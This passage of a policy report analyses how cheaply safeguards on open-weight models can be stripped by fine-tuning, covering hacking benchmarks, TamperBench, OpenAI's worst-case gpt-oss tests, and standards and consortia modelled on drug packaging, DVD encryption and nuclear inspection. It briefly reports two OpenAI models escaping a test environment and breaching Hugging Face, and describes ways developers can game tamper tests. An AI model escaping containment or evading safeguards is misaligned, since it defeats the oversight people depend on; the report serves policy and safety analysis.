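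Harm doesn't rise in proportion to a benchmark score, so the true difference could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest. There is some reason to think it was large. When the American and British institutes that test AI models evaluated Kimi K3 in July, it did not manage to run code of the attacker's choice, the most severe outcome, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. In Anthropic's tests on the same benchmark, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, according to Vonk. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, did so in 56. Kimi K3 may therefore have been no substitute for GLM-5.3 in the hardest attacks.

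The same reasoning suggests that Moonshot's later restraint had a limited effect. People who want help with hacking can use GLM-5.3 instead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so cutting the hacking data hindered those willing to switch only if Kimi K3.1 Pro would otherwise have been better at hacking than GLM-5.3. The cut may still stop people who wouldn't switch.

No developer stays in the lead for long. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 probably led when it came out on 16 June 2026. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had promised for the end of July, outperformed it at hacking, and GLM-5.3 overtook both about a month later. GLM-5.3's lead lasted longer. At the end of October, the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks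 in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

A developer therefore can't be sure in advance how much its protection will be worth. It has to decide on a filter before pretraining, perhaps many months before release, and a competitor may move ahead in the meantime. The developer could also find itself in the lead on a dangerous skill without having planned for it. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, without a new pretraining run, and the model's score on ExploitBench more than doubled in two months. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai had aimed mainly to make the model better at finding flaws, and that its skill at exploiting them grew even more than Z.ai had intended.

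### How soon open models catch up with closed ones

Attackers could in principle also use closed models, but the developers of those models still control them. Defenders can therefore prepare during the time it takes open-weight models to catch up. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag for hacking at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

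The range comes largely from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, where they had to plan and carry out a whole attack. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI regards the second comparison as weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than short tasks. It also notes that it made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

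AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether open models would soon match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared. GLM-5.3 came out about four months later and nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. CAISI found GLM-5.3 clearly weaker than the best American models, but also put it about four months behind them. So the lag does not seem to have widened.

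This gives a rough idea of how long one open-weight developer's lead over another could be, though it is a different quantity. If a developer released a perfectly protected open-weight model as good at hacking as the best closed one, and its competitors kept to the recent pace, a strippable model of equal ability would follow in four to seven months. At $4 million of prevented harm a month, the protection would be worth $16 million to $28 million. Defenders would get those months in addition to any time they had already had while only closed models had the capability.

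A shorter lag makes protection less valuable because it reduces the longest lead a developer can expect. It may also increase the potential harm, because capabilities that reach the public sooner can do more damage while defenders are still unprepared.

### The price of a barrier that lasts

Even if no competitor catches up, stripping a safeguard gets cheaper as algorithms improve and computing prices fall. Suppose a developer wants stripping to cost at least $10,000 for three years, to give society time to put other defences in place. The research group Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year, and that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation each year. Together, these trends cut the cost of the same result by a factor of 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year, or about 74 over three years, so stripping would have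 to cost about $740,000 today. That is roughly 600 times the estimate for GLM-5.3.

The answer is very sensitive to the rate of decline and to how long the barrier has to last. The table gives the stripping cost needed today to keep a $10,000 barrier in place under different assumptions.

| Yearly fall in cost | For 3 months | For 7 months | For 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (cheaper hardware only) | $10,900 | $12,200 | $27,000 |
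| 4.2-fold (algorithms improve threefold) | $14,300 | $23,100 | $741,000 |
| 8.4-fold (algorithms improve sixfold) | $17,000 | $34,600 | $5.9 million |

It is doubtful that the threefold figure for algorithms belongs in the calculation, because it measures how much cheaper it becomes to train a new model to a given standard. Someone who strips a model starts from fixed weights that are already trained, and stripping methods may improve faster or slower than training methods. They can also improve in jumps. Experience alone accounts for the 3.7-fold difference between Anthropic's two figures for GLM-5.3, which equals nearly a year's decline at the 4.2-fold rate.

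The calculation also includes only the cost of computing. For a filtered model, an attacker needs suitable texts and the skill to use them, which may cost more than the computing. But these costs too could fall abruptly if someone publishes a good set of texts or AI agents learn to do the engineering.

No safeguard can raise the cost of stripping a model above the cost of training an equivalent one from scratch, because nobody would pay more to strip it. A stripping cost of $740,000 is therefore impossible for a model that cost $500,000 to train, but possible for one that cost $20 million. If costs fall 4.2-fold a year, training an equivalent of the $20 million model would cost about $270,000 after three years, still well above the roughly $10,000 that stripping would cost by then.

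Three years is probably longer than protection needs to last for the most capable models. If competitors release an equally capable strippable model after three to seven months, attackers who can switch no longer need to break the safeguard. At the 4.2-fold rate, stripping would then only need to cost $14,000 to $23,000 today. This is still 12 to 19 times the estimate for GLM-5.3, but a far more realistic goal for researchers than $740,000. A longer-lasting barrier would become valuable if most leading developers protected their models, because attackers would then have no better model to switch to.

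The $10,000 figure may be the weakest input. It would deter many individual attackers, but they could all use a single stripped copy, so the barrier has to exceed the most that anyone willing to publish one would spend. That publisher could be a criminal group, a government, or an enthusiast who objects to safeguards on principle and has no wish to attack anyone.

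## Shared standards

A shared standard is a common rule that states how well developers must protect their models against tampering and how testers check this. It sets one level of protection for all developers, who otherwise have even more levels to choose from than the seven levels of effort available to the students in van Huyck and colleagues' experiments. In an assurance game, a credible standard might be enough by itself. Once each developer is confident enough that the others will comply, complying is profitable and no punishment is needed.

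A standard needs a penalty to work in the prisoner's dilemma. If skipping the investment gains a developer $1.2 million, as in the earlier example, and testers detect this half the time, the penalty has to exceed $2.4 million. A written standard still helps, because competitors can't react to a developer that falls short until they agree on what falling short means.

A binding standard also removes the competitive disadvantage of investing in tamper resistance. A developer that cuts hacking data from its training set, for instance, may lose customers to competitors that keep it. Those customers have no reason to switch if the standard binds every developer they might choose. Under a voluntary standard, developers are still tempted to keep the data to avoid losing customers.

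In the pure externality case, each developer loses $1.5 million if all five comply. A standard alone doesn't reduce that loss, so the developers would prefer no standard, or one they already meet. To outsiders, a standard that costs nothing to meet can look much like one that has solved an assurance game, because in both cases developers sign quickly and without complaint.

### Drug packaging after the Tylenol murders

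Manufacturers sometimes ask for a binding rule. In autumn 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of the painkiller Tylenol that someone had laced with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary made Tylenol, recalled about 31 million bottles. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from about 35% to under 10%. Other companies' capsules were just as easy to open.

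The trade body for makers of non-prescription drugs, the Proprietary Association, worked with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and pressed for a uniform federal rule. Local governments had begun to write their own rules, so a company that sold nationally could have had to package the same pills in several different ways. The FDA issued its rule in early November, a little over five weeks after the first deaths. It required most non-prescription medicines to have a barrier or indicator that would show shoppers if someone had opened the package. Companies could choose the method, such as a plastic band around the cap or a foil seal under it, but they all had the same deadlines.

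The companies had good commercial reasons to agree. Seals were cheap, and customers wanted them because they themselves were at risk of being poisoned. Johnson & Johnson put Tylenol back on sale with three seals before the first deadline. Most manufacturers probably gained more from seals than they spent on them, so at worst this was an assurance game, in which each company would add seals if it expected the others to.

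Even with the rule in place, a woman in New York State died in 1986 after taking poisoned Tylenol capsules from a package with the new seals. Johnson & Johnson then stopped selling non-prescription drugs in capsules, and the FDA later tightened its requirements for them. In 1998 the FDA replaced the term "tamper-resistant" with "tamper-evident", which is more accurate for a seal that reveals tampering without preventing it.

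Evidence of tampering is of little use for open-weight models, because someone who downloads a stripped model usually wants it stripped. The likely victims are also not the customers. But the Tylenol case suggests that AI developers might ask for a rule after a disaster that frightens their own customers, or when several governments have started to write conflicting laws. American states are already legislating while Congress is at an impasse, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, although mostly on narrower subjects such as chatbots.

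### What a standard has to specify

The FDA could keep its packaging rule short because a shopper can see a broken seal. Nobody can see how hard it is to remove a model's safeguards, so a standard for tamper resistance has to specify which capabilities it covers, how to measure resistance, which kinds of tampering to test, what counts as a pass, who does the testing and when the rule changes. A developer that wants to comply with little effort can exploit each of these choices.

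A shared standard has to define which capabilities it covers. If the definition is narrow, a developer can remove only what the test covers. For example, it might weaken a model's ability to attack known software flaws but leave its ability to find new ones. A broad definition would also cover ordinary biology or programming, which customers pay for. The standard also has to say which versions of a model it applies to. Further training can make a model much better at hacking, as it did with GLM-5.3, so a pass for one version shouldn't carry over to the next.

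Counting training steps or tokens can make a safeguard look stronger than it is, because even ten thousand steps may cost very little. A developer could also use up the tester's steps without removing any knowledge from the model, by rewriting the weights as Rosati and colleagues did, so that the model learns more slowly at first.

A measure in money is harder to manipulate, because testers can spend their budget on whatever works best. But the standard has to specify what the budget includes and how experienced the team is, since differences in these accounted for the gap between Anthropic's two figures for GLM-5.3. The total cost to an experienced team, including staff time and suitable texts, is probably the most informative measure, but it is also the most expensive to determine.

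A safeguard that survives one kind of tampering may fail against another. Developers will want a short, public list of the kinds tested so that they know what they have to achieve, but some will then train their models to withstand only those kinds. The testers could therefore publish most of the list and keep a few items secret.

One way to set the threshold is to compare a new model, with its safeguards removed, to the open-weight models that people can already download. This fits what is known about displacement, since protecting a model that adds no new capability prevents little harm if people can misuse existing models instead. But the permitted level of capability can rise with each release. If each release may exceed the best existing model by 5%, ten in a row can raise the level by 63% without breaking the rule.

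A fixed threshold avoids the creep but offers less protection as removing safeguards gets cheaper, so the standard would have to set it high enough at the start to allow for this.

A developer that tests its own model has little reason to try hard to remove the safeguards, and it can easily produce a failed attempt. An outside firm that the developer chooses and pays may not want to upset its client. Developers can abuse even an honest test if they can repeat it in private. Suppose each version of a poorly protected model has an independent 10% chance of passing by luck. A developer that submits ten versions then has about a 65% chance that at least one passes, and it can publish that one. Testers could prevent this by registering every attempt and reporting the failures too.

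A shared standard that rarely changes will miss new kinds of tampering, but if it changes often, developers won't know what they have to meet, because they choose their training data filters many months before release. Developers could instead follow the version in force when pretraining began, though some would then claim to have started earlier than they did.

### TamperBench as a yardstick

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is at least a candidate for a common test. It examines how the inventors of four well-known defences had evaluated them. None of six common measures of safety and general ability had been used for more than one of the defences, so nobody could tell which defence was best.

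TamperBench, which appeared in February 2026, is free software that applies nine kinds of tampering to a model and scores the result. Two of the nine imitate a customer who fine-tunes the model for a harmless purpose. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complies with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers are. For each kind of tampering, the software tries 40 combinations of settings. It keeps the most harmful result in which the model loses no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

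Without that last condition, the most "harmful" version of one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, was one whose score on the knowledge test had fallen from 59% to 18%. It would have complied with an attacker's requests, but its answers might not have been much help.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, mainly from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. Five were versions of a single Meta model to which other researchers had added defences. All 21 scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before tampering, the model with that defence got only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the original. Most of the gap came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

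The team also ran its own tests of seven published defences on three models. None withstood the full range of tampering while keeping the model useful. The team also tried a weaker version of one attack, partly by limiting it to 64 training steps. One defence, after some adjustment, cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 under the weaker attack but made little difference at full strength. A developer that could choose its own test could therefore report an excellent result for a safeguard that barely works.

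Comparisons between model families were less clear. Alibaba's Qwen3 models were generally less harmful after tampering if they had been through post-training, while the opposite was true for Meta's Llama 3. A customer therefore can't assume that a developer's ordinary safety training is a good indicator of tamper resistance.

TamperBench would need more work before it could serve as an official standard. The published tests cover only refusals, although the software could also test filtered models, which have shown more promising results. Most of the models tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as smaller ones from the same families, but GLM-5.3 is more than ten times as large as either. The scores also show only how harmful a model could become within a fixed number of attempts, not what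 the tampering cost.

Because every model did badly, any pass mark based on these scores would currently either fail all of them or be too low to mean much. A more realistic first standard would require developers to run a common test and publish the result. This would be a real change, because Casper and colleagues found that only one developer in ten had reported any tampering tests. Published results would also let careful developers build a reputation for their care.

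### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

The one developer was OpenAI, and other companies could copy much of what it did. Before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, a team there tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who has technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but can't train a comparable model from scratch.

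The team first trained a version of gpt-oss to stop refusing. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model remained about as capable as before. The team then trained the model to be as good as possible at biology, and separately at hacking.

OpenAI released gpt-oss even though the refusals had failed completely, because it based the decision on how capable the model would be without them. The modified versions did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. An internal advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach that level either, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

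Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The version of gpt-oss trained for biology was generally the most capable. But on most of the biology tests, a competitor's model already did about as well as the released version of gpt-oss, so the team judged the additional risk to be small. They acknowledge that they did not fine-tune the competitors' models in the same way and so underestimated how dangerous those could become. That makes gpt-oss look riskier by comparison, so it doesn't undermine their conclusion. A more serious concern is that a relative threshold can creep upward, since each of the next ten models may also add only a little risk.

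One side result shows why a standard should test outcomes instead of asking developers what they did. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets, so it would have received full credit on a questionnaire about whether developers filter their data. Yet the model was no worse at biology than one would expect from o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without that reduction.

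Other developers could adopt the same basic procedure. They would specify an attacker and a budget, try to make the model as dangerous as that attacker could, compare it with what is already available, and publish the findings. Few could match OpenAI's effort, which used its most effective internal training methods. A small company that runs a weak version of the test will get a reassuring result. A shared testing body with its own budget would be better.

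A model can also pass this kind of test because it isn't very capable, as gpt-oss did in 2025. An open-weight model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 might well fail, and its developer would then need safeguards that withstand tampering or a reason to publish anyway.

### The European code and the White House accord

Two sets of official rules already exist. The European Commission published the final Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily, but it sets out a way to comply with the EU's compulsory AI Act. The Act places extra duties on models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Publishing the weights does not exempt a model from these duties.

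The code's chapter on safety and security requires safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. Developers must also take into account how they plan to release and distribute the model. These clauses seem to demand more from a developer that publishes its weights, because anyone can then fine-tune the model. The chapter suggests measures such as filtering training data and holding the weights back at first.

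The code does not set a minimum level of robustness. Each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them to the Commission's AI Office. This is understandable, given how poor the available measurements are. But two developers can both comply while protecting their models very differently, so a signature does not tell other developers much about how well the signatory protects its models, which is what they need to know in an assurance game. The AI Office could help by naming a common test. The test would have some force because, from August 2026, the Act allows the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

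Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Mistral were among the first signatories in 2025. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the initial list.

The American equivalent is much looser. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement at the White House. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but both describe the same date, signatories and four main points. Amazon, Mistral and the Chinese developers did not sign.

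The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment. They also agreed to have an internal team check these controls, hire an independent external auditor, and have a board committee oversee the arrangement. In December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to hire its auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by the end of January 2027. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

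None of the four points mentions open weights or tampering. An auditor could confirm that every control on a company's servers works and still learn nothing about a model that people run on their own machines. The minimum standards are also internal, so six auditors may each check different things.

The agreement also has no enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as deliberately light-touch, with a vague reference to future laws. Six close competitors may have been able to sign because it required little of them, as one would expect in a pure externality. It could equally be the first step towards something stricter, and the heads of Anthropic and Meta both described it as a start. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.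 They could use those meetings to adopt a tampering test for open-weight models, which their new auditors could run.

The table shows how far each of these efforts settles the choices that a standard has to make.

| Choice | TamperBench | gpt-oss tests | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Answering harmful requests in general | Biology, hacking | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, loss of control | Hacking, biology, chemistry |
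| Measure | Harmfulness after tampering | Skill after fine-tuning | Up to the developer | None |
| Kinds of tampering | Nine | Fine-tuning on a large budget | Fine-tuning attacks, as an example | None |
| Threshold | None | OpenAI's "High" level, plus a comparison with other models | Up to the developer | None |
| Tester | Anyone | OpenAI, with some outside tests | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | Internal team and external auditor |

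### One weak DVD player

Even a detailed standard that binds everyone can fail. When film studios began to sell DVDs in the 1990s, they encrypted most of them with a system called CSS. Manufacturers of DVD players needed secret keys to decrypt the films, and they could get them only by signing a licence. The licence required them to prevent copying and to hide their keys well enough that users couldn't extract them. A company that refused to sign couldn't legally make a player that worked with most films. Because the same requirements applied to every manufacturer, the licence addressed the usual temptation to let competitors bear the cost of protection.

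In 1999 a small group that included a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, obtained a key from a software player whose American maker, Xing, had not hidden it properly. They released DeCSS, a program anyone could use to decrypt DVDs. The designers of CSS had prepared for a leak, so that future discs could be made not to work with a compromised key. But this did not protect discs already sold, and the encryption was weak enough that others soon worked out many more keys. An American court ordered one magazine to take DeCSS off its website, but copies had already spread widely.

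Xing had accepted the same rules as the other manufacturers, but companies bound by the same standard can still differ in competence. For a weakest-link good, one company's mistake is enough to defeat the protection for all. If each company independently has a 98% chance of getting its protection right, the chance that all of them do is 90% with five companies and 36% with fifty. It makes sense to test each product before release, because a later penalty can't bring back a leaked key or a published model. An outside tester might well have noticed Xing's mistake.

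The broken protection still had some value. DVD sales kept growing for years after 1999, and many customers presumably never bothered to copy a film. A model safeguard that stops only unskilled people can likewise be worth having. But a studio can survive many illegal copies, whereas one model stripped of its safeguards could do enormous damage if a malicious person obtained it.

The studios also had leverage over manufacturers that AI developers lack over each other. Manufacturers had to accept the licence because a DVD player was of little use without the keys, but a developer can publish a model without a competitor's permission.

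## Industry consortia

A consortium is an organisation that companies set up to do together what none would do as well alone. AI developers can use one to share the cost of inventing safeguards, exchange information about failures, and discipline members that do too little.

Each of these jobs suits a different game. Sharing research costs helps with a best-shot good, such as a new method. Sharing information helps most in an assurance game, because a developer that can see what the others have done has less reason to doubt them. Disciplining members helps in a prisoner's dilemma, where trusting the others is not enough to make a developer invest. A consortium can't do much about a pure externality, because members that would lose money even if all of them invested have no reason to give it real powers, though they may still join one without such powers.

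### Sharing the cost of a method

Suppose a new method costs $10 million to invent and would be worth $5 million to each of five developers, provided all five use it. No developer would fund it alone, but if all five split the cost, each would pay $2 million.

Each developer then still has to apply the method to its own models, at a cost of, say, $1.5 million. If all five do, each ends up $1.5 million ahead. But by then the $2 million is already spent, so each developer compares only the $1.5 million with its chance of gaining $5 million. Applying the method pays on average if the chance that all four others will apply it is above 30%, which means each of them has to be about 74% likely to. If the method turned out to be worth only $1 million to each developer, none of the five would apply it, even though they had paid for it.

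Pooling also invites free riding. If one developer drops out, the other four can pay $2.5 million each and still come out ahead, so each of the five may hope to be the one that drops out. Research consortia often respond by sharing results only with members who paid. That would be self-defeating for a weakest-link good. The four that paid need the fifth to use the method too, so they would do better to give it away.

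The best candidates for pooling are things that every developer needs and nobody has yet. A usable biology filter is already public, but no comparable filter for hacking is known to spare ordinary programming, and nobody has properly tested filtering on the largest models. Each dangerous field also needs examples labelled by experts, which each developer would otherwise pay for separately. Thinking Machines Lab has started to fund outside work of this kind. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, the lab asks for filters that can find hazardous training data at scale without discarding large amounts of harmless science.

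### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following May. It pools money and shares information.

The money goes through the AI Safety Fund, which the four founders and several philanthropic partners set up in late 2023 with more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That is about what the single hypothetical method above would cost, and the fund covers AI safety research in general. One result was a test of models' virology knowledge, which the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists among its achievements.

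Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information under a voluntary agreement from March 2025, which covers weaknesses in models, attempts to attack them, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals. The Forum also plans to share material too sensitive to publish. This could include a set of labelled examples for filtering, which would also show readers what is dangerous.

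So far this exchange of information seems to have been most useful for closed models, which a company can update as soon as it learns of a new jailbreak. A warning that someone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model helps the developer only with its next model.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) acknowledges that further training can quickly undo trained refusals. It lists safeguards that persist despite modification as an area for continuing work but gives no method for building them. By the end of July 2026, the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, none with open-weight models or tampering in the title, according to its list of *Publications*. One brief was about adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a closed model's answers. The members may have prioritized that problem because it costs them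 money directly.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI systems may increasingly help users restore capabilities that developers filtered out of specialised biology models. Tampering would then take less effort, even if attackers became no more skilled.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, shortly after a security breach at Hugging Face. Two OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment carried out the breach, and closed models refused to help investigate it. The alliance's founders concluded that defenders need capable AI they can run themselves, and set out to build and share open security tools.

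The alliance grew from about two dozen organisations to more than 120 in the eight days to 4 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Since it grew so quickly, it probably doesn't require much of its members. They included banks, chip makers and security firms, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Those three don't avoid such groups in general, since all of them had backed an earlier coalition for securing AI applications, alongside Nvidia and Microsoft (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

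The alliance's main proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Members would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. SAFE would then warn those affected, look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the proposed deadlines include 72 hours to tell customers about a credible data exposure, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary account. The publication also questions how widely companies will adopt the guidelines.

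The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says that SAFE is meant for learning, "rather than focusing on blame or enforcement", and cites NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. American pilots have a selfish reason to report, because those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. SAFE can't offer companies the same incentive because it has no penalties to waive. Confidentiality makes reporting less embarrassing, but companies can avoid the embarrassment altogether by not reporting.

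SAFE could in principle cover tampering, because its proposed reviews include models and their safeguards. But attackers tamper with models on their own computers and won't report it. Hugging Face, which helped draft the proposal, is better placed than most to notice, since people publish modified models on its site. For each new model, it could report how soon copies with the safeguards removed appear and how many people download them.

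Nothing the alliance had produced by September 2026 seems to address tamper resistance. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes dozens of contributions from members, such as ways to verify an AI agent's identity, limits on what an agent can access, and scanners for flaws in code. Mistral contributed a safety classifier, which is separate from the model and easy to leave out. Hugging Face's file format for weights prevents people from hiding malicious code in the file, but it doesn't make the model harder to retrain.

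The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took over the alliance's governance that September. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) describes the alliance as still focused on the controls around agents. SAFE was still the only proposal open for comment on the alliance's website.

The omission is deliberate. Nvidia's launch statement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, concedes that people can weaken the safeguards on open models, but argues that such risks are not unique to open systems and that safety also depends on everything around the model. Controls around the model help a company run an agent safely, which is what most members want, but they do little against someone who chooses to run the model without them. The alliance has the expertise to work on tampering, because its members include EleutherAI,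 which developed the *Deep Ignorance* filter.

All seven American and French companies in the table of open-weight developers near the start of this report belong to at least one of the Forum and the alliance, but none of the four Chinese companies does.

### Nuclear operators inspect each other

Neither body disciplines its members for weak safeguards. Two industries that tried such discipline after a disaster illustrate what it takes.

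In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread the situation. A valve had stuck similarly at an Ohio plant eighteen months earlier, without serious damage, but the lesson had not reached Three Mile Island. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American utility with a nuclear plant joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, takes its title from the utilities' fear that one more accident at any plant could ruin them all.

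INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks about every two years. The team includes people who work at other utilities, so they can recognize a badly run control room. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the utilities' chief executives at a private annual meeting. Executives whose plants did badly are in the room when their peers, whose opinion probably matters most to them, see the grades.

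The grades also affect insurance costs. The utilities own a mutual insurance company, which requires INPO membership and charges well-run plants less. American law separately makes the utilities share some of the cost of each other's accidents. A government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, backs up INPO and can close a plant.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO needed that regulator, because peer pressure worked there only once the plant was already closed and losing money. INPO had criticised the plant for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had done little. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company at the highest level with a scathing letter about its management, and the chairman and president both left within months.

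American reactors did become more reliable. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one by the early 1990s. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and because every utility joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison.

### Chemical companies assess themselves

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Chemical companies, too, realised that they could suffer for a competitor's disaster. In 1988 their American trade association started a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association did not send inspectors or expel those that fell behind.

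Many companies had not joined this programme, so researchers could check whether it made a difference. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used the US government's public register of toxic emissions to follow about 3,600 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that estimate. They then combined the pl
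ants' scores into a yearly score for each company, which they could compare before and after the programme began.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, which is consistent with some joining to improve their image. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and more slowly by some of King and Lenox's estimates. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

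The programme may have worked better against accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about two thirds. Companies choose whether to join, so both studies depend on how well the researchers corrected for differences between members and non-members. But both results can be right, because an explosion makes the news and costs the plant's owner a great deal, whereas few people notice if emissions fall more slowly than they should. A weak safeguard on an AI model, like slow progress on emissions, is likely to go unnoticed, at least until somebody uses the model in an attack.

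### What made the difference

Both industries had recently seen a disaster at one company hurt all the others, so a shared threat alone can't explain why INPO did better. The table compares the two programmes on features that could explain the difference, and also covers open-weight developers.

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's disaster hurts all | Yes | Yes | Partly, and less across borders |
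| Outsiders inspect each firm | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Firms learn who is lagging | Yes, in private | Hardly | Hardly |
| Lagging costs money | Yes, through insurance | No | No |
| A regulator can step in | Yes, by closing a plant | Yes, but not to enforce the codes | In the EU, with no set minimum |
| All the relevant firms belong | Yes | No | No |
| Firms compete for customers | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

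Two cases are too few to show which of these mattered most, but the last row may matter more than it seems to. In the 1980s most American utilities had a local monopoly and could usually pass approved costs on to their customers, so they lost nothing by showing another utility's engineers around and gained no customers by spending less on safety. INPO's members were probably close to an assurance game already, and the insurance discount and the regulator dealt with the remaining temptation to defect. Chemical companies competed with each other, so they faced something more like a prisoner's dilemma, with no penalty to change their incentives.

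Open-weight developers look more like the chemical companies. They could most easily meet the two conditions that concern information, which are outside inspection and knowing who is lagging. A consortium could hire an independent team to measure the stripping cost of each member's next model and show all the results to the members' chief executives. INPO draws some of its inspectors from other member companies, but the consortium couldn't, because no developer would let a competitor study its training data. The inspectors would also have to finish before the model's release, whereas INPO can return to a badly run plant and demand changes.

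In an assurance game, private grades might be enough. A developer that saw good results from all the others would know it was not investing alone. Private grades would do less in a prisoner's dilemma, where bad results would only confirm that skipping the work goes unpunished. Publishing the grades would then add some pressure from governments and the press, though developers would be less willing to submit their models. Responsible Care moved in this direction in the 2000s, when the trade association began to require outside auditors to certify its members.

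The lack of a regulator is harder to make up for. INPO could rely on a government agency that could stop a utility from earning money, but no American agency has comparable power over open-weight models. A consortium can expel a member, but expulsion from a body like the Open Secure AI Alliance would bring a developer little more than bad publicity.

### What competitors may agree on

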